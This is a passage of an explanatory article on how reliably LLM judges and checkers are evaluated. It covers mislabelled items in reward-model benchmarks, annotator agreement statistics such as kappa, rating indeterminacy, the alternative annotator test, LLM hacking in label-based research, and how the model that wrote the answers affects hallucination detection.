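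Simply estimating d works less well, because the fitting procedure can converge on a misleading solution. For one mislabelled item in RewardBench 2, it gave d = 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, even though the falling curve fitted better. Wrong labels could also distort the ability estimates. To limit this, Land and Bikel estimated ability from the 16,300 items on which better models clearly did better, then kept those estimates fixed while fitting each item.

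### What the audit flagged

The researchers first removed 1,822 items that were little use for measuring ability, mostly because every generative model had given the same answer. The indicator flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164 items.

| Benchmark | Items fitted | Flagged (Δℓ > 0) | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 | 6.5% |
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 | 4.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 | 10.1% |
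| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 | 8.7% |
| Three multiple-choice sets | 6,322 | 32 | 0.5% |

These shares are not error rates, since some flagged labels are right and some wrong labels are not flagged. To estimate the indicator's precision, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read arguments from models on both sides and then classify items as mislabelled, correctly labelled or subjective. With subjective items left out of the ranking, GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the top 200 flagged items as mislabelled. Precision was lower further down the ranking. GPT-5.4 classified 81% of all 874 flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones.

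A much simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten most capable models rejected the recorded answer, did nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. Most of the signal therefore comes from the best models disagreeing with the recorded answer, and the forced curves add a few points. The indicator also needs many models. Its precision in the top 100 fell from 98% with the full panel to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven, where the simple method reached 75%.

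RM-Bench supplied over two-thirds of the flagged items, partly because its style variants repeat the same errors, so there are fewer than 874 separate mistakes. RewardBench 2 had the highest share of items flagged even though most of its prompts were new, so new prompts alone don't guarantee good labels.

Land and Bikel inspected flagged items by hand and found three main sources of trouble.

In one RM-Bench item, the task is to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The chosen answer only restates the task in one sentence, while the rejected answer contains a working program. Liu and colleagues' procedure had shortened the chosen answer until it was useless but kept its label. The indicator flagged 32% of the items in RM-Bench's hard chat section, where the rejected answer always has the more elaborate style.

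A JudgeBench question asks how far prey dropped by a hawk travels along a curved path. The original textbook problem gives the correct answer, 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro's ten-option version wrongly marks 198.7 metres as correct. JudgeBench copied that key, so it pairs a "correct" answer of 198.7 with an "incorrect" answer of 202.7, and a judge that works out the distance will find that both are wrong.

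Some benchmark questions have no single best answer. In one GSM8K problem, a carriage ride has three paid hours. The first costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The total is $105 if the price doubles every hour, or $75 if every later hour costs twice as much as the first. The answer key lists only $75.

The indicator missed some of the clearest errors because it compares how often stronger and weaker models fail an item, and on some items every model fails. On 27 items, every generative model rejected the answer recorded as better. Land and Bikel read these items and judged 22 mislabelled and 5 subjective. In one of the 22, the question is "How do you make escargot?", and the answer recorded as better is a one-sentence summary, while the other is a full recipe.

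### A reward model that agreed with the wrong labels

A good judge should often disagree with a wrong label. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel had detected as wrong, compared with 38% for the other reward models.

The difference could affect rankings. In Malik and colleagues' results, this model led RewardBench 2 with 84.1, two points ahead of the runner-up. Land and Bikel's review covered 63 RewardBench 2 items with a Δℓ above 0.05. Because the benchmark weights its six sections equally, those items account for about 4% of the total score. If the model agreed with 78% of their labels instead of 38%, its score would rise by about 1.6 points. This estimate is rough because the 78% and 38% figures are for all the preference benchmarks combined.

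One possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's training data included benchmark items or labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a training mixture of 40 million preference pairs, and Land and Bikel note that this mixture, like the benchmarks, drew on public preference datasets. Even if the developers did not train on the benchmarks themselves, if a wrong label in an older dataset was copied into both the training data and the benchmark, the model would learn the mistake and be marked correct for repeating it.

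The other explanation is over-optimisation. Developers can adjust their training data, or choose between versions of a model, according to benchmark scores. A model can then learn a benchmark's labelling patterns without having seen its items. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse performance in the language models trained with them. That result predates the Skywork model, so it supports the general mechanism but is only weak evidence about this case.

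Response data can't separate the two explanations because it shows only which answer the model picked, and both predict that the model will pick the recorded answer on mislabelled items. The training data might settle the question, but Skywork released it only for an earlier generation of reward models. New items with the same kinds of labelling mistakes would also help. Memorised labels would be no use on them, while a model that had learned the labelling habits would still agree with the mistakes. Land and Bikel also allow that the model may share a benchmark's labelling rule for some other, more innocent reason. They treat the 78% as a reason to investigate, not as proof of either explanation.

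### When strong models make the same mistake

The 95% precision figure measures agreement with GPT-5.4, which is also a strong model. If most strong models make the same error on a topic, they will reject a correct label and the indicator will flag the item. GPT-5.4 will then probably mark the label as wrong too, and the false alarm will count as a true positive.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Land and Bikel tested whether the ranking depended on GPT-5.4's own answers by removing it from the panel and repeating the analysis. The ranking hardly changed, but as they acknowledge, this test can't rule out errors that GPT-5.4 shares with the other models.

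GPQA Diamond is a partial test because experts wrote its questions and two other experts had to answer each one correctly. Land and Bikel assumed that all its labels were right, but the indicator flagged 6 of the 165 questions, or 3.6%. Across the other benchmarks, it flagged only about 0.9% of the items whose labels GPT-5.4 classified as sound. False alarms were about four times as common on the expert questions, although six items are too few for a precise comparison and some of the six labels may be wrong. Land and Bikel suggest that weak models guess on these questions while stronger ones settle on the same plausible wrong option, which produces the same falling curve as a wrong label.

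The researchers read every item with a Δℓ above 0.05, except those in GPQA. They report that GPT-5.4 found many real failures but sometimes defended a recorded answer when "subjective" would have been more accurate. The paper presents a selection of these cases but does not give a human-checked version of the 95% figure. The researchers recommend using the indicator to choose items for human review, rather than to change labels automatically. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also uses patterns in models' answers to choose questions for expert review.

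### Does the labelling model set a ceiling?

A related objection comes from research on search engines, where language models increasingly decide which documents are relevant to a query. Soboroff argued in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that a language model used to write the reference labels becomes "a ceiling on performance". A judge that improved on the labelling model would score lower than an exact copy of it, which would score 100%.

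Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, show how misleading an LLM judge's scores can be when the systems being scored already use its judgments. They reordered the results of search systems from a 2024 competition with Umbrela, an LLM-based relevance checker. When Umbrela also did the scoring, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1. Under human judgments, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72. Reordering with Umbrela did improve the results by human standards, so its judgments were useful inside the search systems.

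The objection applies most directly to the factuality section of RewardBench 2, where two language models supplied the labels. Requiring the models to agree removes many errors that only one model makes, but leaves those that both make.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids the ceiling, although a language model wrote its test items. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same reference document and, on instruction, put a flaw in one turn of one of them, such as a contradiction of an earlier statement or an invented answer to a question the document doesn't cover. The label comes from the instruction, so GPT-5.5 never has to work out which conversation is better. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.5 on this test, so the model that wrote the items didn't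 set a strict ceiling.

The labels can still be wrong if GPT-5.5 fails to follow the instruction or adds a second flaw by accident. The researchers had GPT-5.5 check its own work with the intended label in view, and 821 of 1,200 pairs passed. They then dropped 118 pairs on which all 21 judges had the same result, which left 703. They examined a random 120 of these by hand and found that 17 were noisy or ambiguous, or 14%, with a plausible range of roughly 9% to 22%. In some of the 17, one conversation was still clearly better and only the type of flaw was ambiguous.

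Tang and colleagues call the noise rate low. They removed the 17 pairs and then the hardest 5% of the rest, another 34 pairs, because the problems were concentrated among the hardest items. That left 652 pairs in the published set. At the audited rate, about 83 of the 583 unexamined pairs would have problems. Even if the 34 hardest pairs were all among those 83, about 49 would remain, or 7.5% of the published set.

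Removing the hardest items may discard valid ones, since a pair that nearly every judge fails may have a bad label or may need a better judge than any in the study. If the label is good, deleting the pair brings back a kind of ceiling, this time set by the whole group of judges. Restoring the hardest 5% did not change the order of the top ten in the current ranking. The removal could matter more for future judges, although Tang and colleagues recalculate the cut whenever the set of judges changes.

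The choice of generator had a larger effect. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first. Each of the two generators therefore ranked higher on the conversations it had written. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, had expected GPT-4o to find its own JudgeBench pairs unusually hard. This difference may be due to how the two benchmarks get their flaws. JudgeBench uses mistakes that GPT-4o made while trying to answer correctly, and a model is likely to miss such mistakes again when judging. In RankJudge, the generator inserts flaws on request, and it may recognise its own way of writing them.

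## Reviewers of safety arguments and code: when experts disagree

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe, secure or reliable enough for its intended use. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices submit these arguments to regulators, and one can exceed 500 pages. LLMs could speed up the reviewing, but people testing them have no existing dataset of labels to use, because reference reviews are confidential. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, therefore had a person rate the LLMs' reviews.

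### Ratings in place of an answer key

The researchers chose four published assurance cases. Two were for driving systems, one for a pump that lets patients dose themselves with painkillers, and one for a messaging server. Four models reviewed each case on four criteria, such as whether the argument's structure is correct and whether its evidence is convincing. The researchers used three versions of the prompts: plain, with step-by-step instructions, and with both the instructions and a worked example. They ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

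Two of the paper's authors, each with at least five years of software engineering experience, separately rated a random sample of the reviews. They met several times to agree on guidelines, and one of them then rated all 960 reviews alone. Each of three qualities had a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). *Informativeness* is how concretely a review explains itself, *coherence* is how free it is of invented or false statements, and *usefulness* is how much it helps. The table gives averages over the four criteria.

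| Model | Informativeness, worked example | Coherence, worked example | Usefulness, worked example | All three, worked example | All three, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.68 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.33 | 2.16 | 3.08 | 2.19 | 3.07 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 2.83 | 3.13 | 2.49 | 3.59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.50 | 2.48 | 3.61 | 2.53 | 3.32 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that LLMs can assist human reviewers but not replace them. All four models are now old, so their scores are out of date, but anyone who tests a newer reviewer without an answer key has the same measurement problem.

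Some of the models' mistakes were clear-cut. The pump's assurance case uses the label G3 for two different claims, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. The diagram shows supporting evidence only for the second, but Gemini reported that neither had any.

Usefulness is harder to settle. The models often flagged documents that the assurance case cites but that they had not been given. Yu and colleagues considered these comments unhelpful to professionals who already have the documents, but an outside reviewer without them might welcome the same comments. The paper's definition of usefulness mentions both the developer of the argument and the person reviewing it, so two experts could apply it carefully and give different ratings.

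The paper lists this subjectivity as a threat to internal validity. It says reviewers may disagree about whether a review is correct, which is "expected and typical in qualitative evaluation". As a safeguard, two people took part and agreed on guidelines. That probably made the one assessor's ratings more consistent, but the paper doesn't report how often the two assessors agreed before or after they wrote the guidelines.

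A second assessor who was uniformly stricter would have ranked the models in the same order. An assessor who gave more weight to false statements, or less to detail, might have changed the order, since DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-4.1 by only 0.24 points. The advantage of the worked-example prompt over the plain one is less likely to change with a different assessor, because it is 0.8 to 1.1 points for every model. But the original assessor could probably tell which reviews came from the plain prompt, because the other prompts asked for a distinctive notation, and expectations may have influenced the ratings.

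The paper does measure agreement between the models, which also scored the assurance cases themselves from 1 to 5. Their average scores were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they agreed on the scores for individual cases about as often as they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. These kappas are rough, because there were only four cases and the measure counts a 2 and a 3 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 5.

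### Double annotation in MCR-Bench

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, had at least two people check every item of MCR-Bench, a benchmark for LLMs that review code. Its 2,269 tasks come from *pull requests* on GitHub, which are proposed code changes that developers discuss and revise before accepting them. The reference artefact for each task is a list of defects, with each defect's description, location, severity, and status after each round of discussion (new, open, resolved or reopened).

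A language model drafted the lists of defects from the code changes and the original reviewers' comments. The researchers ran the model three times per task and kept only tasks where all three runs gave the same defects with the same statuses. Two developers from a pool of six then independently checked each remaining task. When they disagreed, a third developer joined as arbitrator, and the three discussed the task until they agreed. The first two developers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87.

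The best of the seven models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of only 0.55 at finding the listed defects, and GPT-5.2 had 0.54.

The kappa of 0.87 measures how often annotators agreed, beyond chance, on whether a draft correctly described the points earlier reviewers had raised and what became of them. It could be this high even if two reviewers of the same code would have raised different points. About 22% of the listed defects are trivial, such as misspellings, and many reviewers would let some of those pass. If a model reports a real problem that no reviewer mentioned, the report counts as a false alarm. Zheng and colleagues attribute 27.8% of false alarms to "over-reviewing", in which a model presents suggestions or speculative concerns as defects, but reviewers can disagree about whether a comment is a suggestion or identifies a trivial defect. The researchers excluded pull requests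 that later turned out to have introduced bugs, which reduces the risk that the original reviewers had missed something serious.

### How filtering can raise agreement

Which items annotators see can affect how much they agree, even if the annotators and instructions stay the same. In Seo and colleagues' fact-checking study, annotators saw only disputed claims and at first agreed on only about half of them. The MCR-Bench annotators saw only tasks that had passed a consistency test.

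Suppose a benchmark starts with 800 clear tasks and 200 hard ones, and two annotators accept or reject a draft answer to each one. They agree on 97% of the clear tasks and 70% of the hard ones, and they accept about half of the drafts. A filter then removes 5% of the clear tasks and 60% of the hard ones, leaving 760 clear tasks and 80 hard ones. Suppose also that checker A is right on 90% of the clear tasks and 50% of the hard ones, while checker B is right on 88% and 65%.

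| | All 1,000 tasks | The 840 left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 0.916 | 0.944 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy of checker A | 0.820 | 0.862 |
| Accuracy of checker B | 0.834 | 0.858 |

Filtering raises the kappa and both checkers' scores, but reverses the checkers' ranking because it removes most of the tasks on which B did better.

The filter in MCR-Bench removed tasks on which three runs of a language model differed. This would raise agreement between human annotators only if they also tend to disagree on those tasks, which seems likely, but the paper doesn't test it. The filter is also more likely to remove tasks with many defects, because every entry must match. If each entry had a 95% chance of matching across the three runs, independently of the others, a task with two defects would pass about 90% of the time and a task with ten defects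 about 60%. The paper doesn't report how many tasks the filter removed or give a kappa for the unfiltered set.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have excluded some especially hard tasks. They defend it by arguing that it makes the annotations more reliable, and that current models' modest scores show the benchmark is still challenging. The first reason is good, since a hard task with an unreliable label adds noise to the score. But the modest scores show only that models can still improve on the remaining tasks, not that those tasks represent code review as a whole. The scores could also be low partly because the reference lists are narrow, so that even an excellent reviewer would lose marks for raising different points.

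### When 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.11

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose two reviewers examine 1,000 code changes for security flaws, which are rare, and each flags 60 changes.

| | B flags the change | B passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags the change | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| A passes it | 50 | 890 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agree on 900 of the 1,000 changes, so p_o = 0.90. But each flags 6% of the changes, so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, and kappa is only (0.90 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. The low kappa reflects a real problem here, since both reviewers flagged only 10 of the 110 changes that at least one of them flagged.

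Careful reviewers can still have a low kappa when flaws are rare. Suppose two reviewers are each wrong on 5% of changes, independently of each other and of whether the change has a flaw. They will agree on 90.5% of changes regardless of how common flaws are, but kappa will be 0.81 if half the changes have flaws and 0.25 if 2% do. In the second case, each reviewer would flag about 68 changes in 1,000, of which only 19 would have a flaw, so the labels for the rare class would be poor even though each reviewer is right 95% of the time.

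A published kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the share of each verdict, which the MCR-Bench paper doesn't report. If its annotators each accepted 90% of what they checked, a kappa of 0.87 would mean they agreed on nearly 98% of it. If they each accepted half, it would mean they agreed on about 94%.

### Disagreement as error and as information

MCR-Bench and the assurance-case study both treat disagreement as an error to resolve, the first through arbitration and the second through agreed guidelines. Researchers who take this approach train the annotators, ask a senior colleague to arbitrate, or take a majority vote, so that each item has one label. Others treat disagreement as information about the item, and keep the distribution of answers or record a set of acceptable answers.

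According to *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), how to handle disagreement between annotators depends on the purpose of the annotations. Training or evaluating a model usually requires one target per item, so the signal that annotators share is what matters. Other studies examine the differences between annotators, and forcing people to agree may remove the variation the researchers want to measure.

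The cause of the disagreement also matters. If one annotator overlooks the evidence under the second G3, keeping that vote preserves a mistake. But suppose 70% of qualified reviewers would call a comment useful and 30% would not, because they have different readers in mind. If the benchmark keeps only the majority label, "useful", a judge that answers "not useful" gets no credit, and a randomly chosen expert would match the label only 70% of the time. If the benchmark kept the distribution, it could reward a judge that predicted the 70–30 split.

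If researchers keep the distribution of answers, three annotators are too few to estimate it well. On items with a 70–30 split, all three would give the same answer 37% of the time, and the item would look undisputed. Careless answers can also be mistaken for minority opinions. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, list untrained annotators, unclear guidelines and subjective tasks among the causes of high disagreement. Researchers can't tell from the agreement figure which of these is responsible, so they have to ask annotators for their reasons.

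### Rating indeterminacy

Even a single annotator may consider more than one answer correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks are *forced-choice*, meaning the annotator must still pick one answer. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a *response set*, which contains all the answers the annotator considers reasonable.

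The change can reverse the ranking of two judges. Suppose the human annotators consider only one answer reasonable for 60 of 100 comments, and both "useful" and "not useful" reasonable for the other 40. When forced to choose between the two, they pick "not useful". Judge 1 shares the annotators' views on all 100 comments but picks "useful" when forced to choose on those 40. Judge 2 gets 15 of the 60 clear comments wrong and considers only "not useful" reasonable for the other 40.

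| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on forced choices | 60% | 85% |
| Identical response sets | 100% | 45% |
| Mean squared error between response sets | 0 | 0.70 |

The last row uses the measure that Guerdan and colleagues recommend. The measure gives each answer a 1 if it is in the response set and a 0 if it isn't, then adds up the squared differences between judge and human. With several annotators, the ones and zeros become the share of people who accept each answer. Judge 2 has an error of 1 on each of the 40 open comments and 2 on each of the 15 clear ones it got wrong, which averages 0.70 over the 100 comments. A judge can't do well by accepting everything, because it would have an error of 1 on every clear comment. Giving credit for any answer in the human set would be simpler, but it would make the test easier for every judge, and nearly useless if most sets contained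 all the options.

Forced choices, where raters must pick one answer even if they find several reasonable, aren't enough to determine which judge is better. Guerdan and colleagues prove that unless the task is *fully specified*, infinitely many patterns of response sets (the answers a rater finds reasonable) are consistent with the same forced choices. A yes-or-no task becomes fully specified if you add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

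To measure the practical effect, they compared nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. For each measure of agreement, they picked the judge that scored best and tested it on deciding which outputs to filter out and on estimating how many outputs have some property. Judges picked by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges picked with response sets. On the fluency ratings in SummEval, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one forced-choice measure, and choosing it added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

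The researchers simulated the human response sets in this experiment because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed a range of probabilities that a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They took this range from the language models' behaviour, which varied widely. For SummEval fluency, the estimated probability ran from 0.1 to 0.53 depending on the model. The experiment therefore shows how large the effect could be if people vary as much as models do. Collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample would help replace the assumption with data, since 100 such items recovered most of the benefit in the simulations.

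### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues keep the forced choices but replace accuracy against a majority vote, which has an unknown ceiling because individual people don't always match the majority either. Their *alternative annotator test* determines whether a language model agrees with a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does. It needs at least three annotators and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items.

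The test leaves out one annotator at a time. Suppose reviewers A and B call a comment useful, C calls it not useful, and the model calls it useful. With C left out, the model agrees with both remaining reviewers and C agrees with neither, so the model wins the item. With A left out, the model and A each agree with B and not with C, so they tie, and both get credit. Over all the items, let ρ_model be the share on which the model does at least as well as the person left out, and ρ_human the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if a significance test supports

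ρ_model > ρ_human − ε

where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, so a model gets the largest allowance where people are most expensive.

The choice of ε can decide the outcome. If ρ_model is 0.80 and ρ_human is 0.85 over 100 items, the model beats the annotator with ε = 0.2 (p is about 0.007 before the correction) but not with ε = 0.1 (p is about 0.2).

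A judge can pass the test with low accuracy or fail it with high accuracy. In WAX, where crowd workers choose among 16 relationships between two words, GPT-4o passed despite matching the majority on only 38% of items. Pairs of workers agreed only 33% of the time. On MT-Bench, where experts compare conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items but failed, beating none of the three experts despite the larger allowance. Pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time.

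Failing the test doesn't prove that the model is worse than people, because a small sample can also prevent a significant result. MT-Bench experts rated about 82 items each on average, compared with 172 for WAX workers. Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing judges by the average of ρ_model over the annotators. On that measure, GPT-4o did slightly better on MT-Bench (0.77) than on WAX (0.73).

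The test accounts for disagreement but still treats the majority's answer as the ideal. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on tasks with fixed categories, a judge that always gives the majority answer gets a perfect average of 1. A judge that faithfully represented a minority of experts would do badly, although the paper also proposes a variant for subjective tasks that takes minority opinions into account.

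The original test also requires the same annotators to label every item. Omar and colleagues collected 20 datasets, and 11 don't meet this requirement. Their successor to the test, AltRA-Test, repeatedly draws a random sample of items and at least three human labels for each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and recalculates the agreement. By default, the model passes if it is clear that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. For instance, if human agreement is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so agreement must stay above 0.34 after the replacement. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test where human agreement is below 0.2, because the labels then contain little shared signal to preserve.

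Across 18 language models, the judge passed in 71 (35%) of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model used the best of five prompting methods, it passed in 95. If the researchers chose the best method on the same items, part of that increase is luck, because each model had five chances to pass.

Neither test would work on the published ratings of assurance-case reviews, which come from one person, or on the two independent checks behind each MCR-Bench task. MCR-Bench also uses an LLM judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, to decide whether a model's comment matches a listed defect. On a 10% sample of comments, the judge agreed with four developers at a weighted kappa of 0.73. Zheng and colleagues don't report how well the developers agreed with one another. If their agreement was about 0.75, the judge is nearly as good as another developer, but if it was 0.95, the judge adds a lot of error to every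 score on the benchmark.

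## Changing the model inside the checker

MCR-Bench's scores depend on one judge model and could change with another. Many evaluations of checkers are similarly limited because they use a single backbone model, and papers seldom report how much their results depend on it.

### Three claims from one experiment

Suppose a developer adds an instruction to the bridge-claim checker's prompt to list the document's conditions before giving a verdict. With one backbone model, accuracy rises from 0.84 to 0.88. The developer could make three claims about this result, and each needs different evidence.

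| Claim | Meaning for the bridge checker | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This prompt works with this model | The new prompt scores about 0.88 with this version of the model | Sound labels, several runs, and enough items like those that users will submit |
| This method beats another when both use this model | With this model, listing the conditions improves the verdicts | Both prompts tested on the same items with the same model version, after equal effort to improve each one |
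| This method works with LLMs in general | Listing the conditions helps most LLM-based checkers | The same comparison with many models, including some that the developer didn't use while writing the prompt |

A gain with one model may not carry over to others. A stronger model might look for conditions without the instruction, so adding it would not help. A weaker one might list the conditions and then ignore them.

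No exact number of models justifies a general claim. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with fewer than about five independent models not to generalise beyond the ones they tested. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reanalysed an experiment as if its six models were a sample from a wider population. The main effects held, but the paper warns that six models give only a very imprecise estimate of how much models differ.

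### LLM hacking

Social scientists increasingly test hypotheses using labels that LLMs assign to texts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. The paper calls this *LLM hacking*, whether or not the researcher intends it.

They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and open-weight models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma families.

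The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the reference labels and once with a model's labels, and checked whether the results agreed at the usual 5% significance level. The table shows how often they disagreed. The overall error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses where the reference labels show a real difference and those where they don't.

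| Source of the labels | Overall error | False positives | Real effects missed | Real effects reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

GPT-4o produced false positives about as often as the smallest Llama model, but it missed and reversed fewer real effects. Random labels rarely produce false positives because their errors fall equally on both groups, while an LLM's errors may fall more on one group.

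Suppose 30% of the sentences in both parties' manifestos are right-wing. A model labels all of these correctly, but it mislabels 10% of the other Conservative sentences and 4% of the other Labour ones as right-wing. With 1,000 sentences from each party, it labels 370 Conservative sentences and 328 Labour ones as right-wing. The difference is statistically significant (p is about 0.049) even though 95% of the labels are correct. A larger sample would make the false result look stronger, because the bias would stay the same while the random error shrank. An LLM judge that compares two chatbots can create a false difference in the same way.

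High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one of Baumann and colleagues' tasks, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The researchers also tried to predict errors from the task, model, prompt, F1 score and strength of the effect, but these factors explained only 15% of the variation, and prompt style explained almost none of it. A researcher therefore can't tell in advance which model or prompt will give a wrong answer to a particular question.

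Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. The high rate is less surprising given that each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations, some with very weak models, but it was still 69.7% with only the seven best models.

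These errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, where a change in the p-value from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion even though the evidence has hardly changed. The researchers also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so their data were cleaner than most. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

### Human labels and preregistration

Human labels were the most reliable remedy that Baumann and colleagues tested. With 100 human labels alone, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 38% for LLM labels used alone or simply mixed with human ones. With 1,000 human labels, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used LLM labels.

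They also tested statistical corrections, which use a human-labelled sample to estimate the LLM's bias and remove it. One, confidence-driven inference, reduced the false positive rate to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But the corrections add uncertainty, and the share of real effects they missed was up to 60 percentage points higher than with the uncorrected mixture. Choosing the most accurate model on a human-labelled sample helped less, lowering the overall error rate by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

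Baumann and colleagues also recommend *preregistration*, which means publishing the choice of model, prompts and analysis before running the study. A researcher can still try many prompts on an existing model before preregistering the one that gives the desired answer. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, therefore propose preregistering the prompt and running the study on the next suitable model to be released. For the four developers they followed, the median wait would have been about 10 days.

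To test the idea, the researchers tried 11 prompts and settings on 20 models from 2025 and 2026, using two tasks with no real effect to find. In one task, the model had to say which of two days' food logs contained fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half the pairs, so the researchers counted a false result if the model chose the later day at least 53% of the time. In 32 of 44 cases (73%), the false result disappeared with the next model. In the other task, finding AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, the figure was 74%.

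On the food task, only about a quarter of all combinations of model and prompt gave a false result. If false results were independent across models, about 76% of them would disappear when the model was changed, close to the 73% observed. Many were probably due to chance, since the threshold was only three percentage points above half on 100 pairs. Changing the model protects well against chance results, but less well against a bias that several models share. For example, on the peer-review task, asking about ten reviews at a time produced false results with three consecutive releases (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

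### The model that wrote the answers

A checker's performance can also depend on which model wrote the text it checks. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) studied this with a simple detector of *hallucinations*, here meaning statements that the source passages don't support. The detector uses a small sentence encoder instead of an LLM judge, but LLM-based checkers can have the same problem.

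The detector builds a graph from the question, the passages retrieved to answer it, and the sentences of the answer. It links a passage to the question or to a sentence when their meanings are similar enough (Shen set the threshold at 0.4). An answer scores high if its sentences have many links to the passages and low if they have few or none. Supported answers should therefore score higher than hallucinated ones.

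Shen tested this on answers from six models in RAGTruth, where people had marked the unsupported parts. The table shows the average score of supported answers minus that of hallucinated ones. A negative number means the hallucinated answers were scored as better supported.

| Model that wrote the answers | Share hallucinated | Score gap, threshold 0.4 | Score gap, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
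| Llama 2 7B | 51.2% | +0.016 | +0.037 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2% | +0.029 | +0.092 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | −0.010 | +0.094 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1% | −0.008 | +0.102 |
| GPT-4 | 4.4% | −0.038 | +0.019 |

Shen's explanation is that weaker models tend to hallucinate in words unrelated to the passages, while stronger ones reuse the passages' wording. Llama 2 13B, for example, mentioned a SIM card that appeared nowhere in the passages, and its answer got the lowest possible score. GPT-4 added an unsupported step to instructions for cleaning a laptop keyboard, but phrased it so much like the passages that the answer got the highest possible score.

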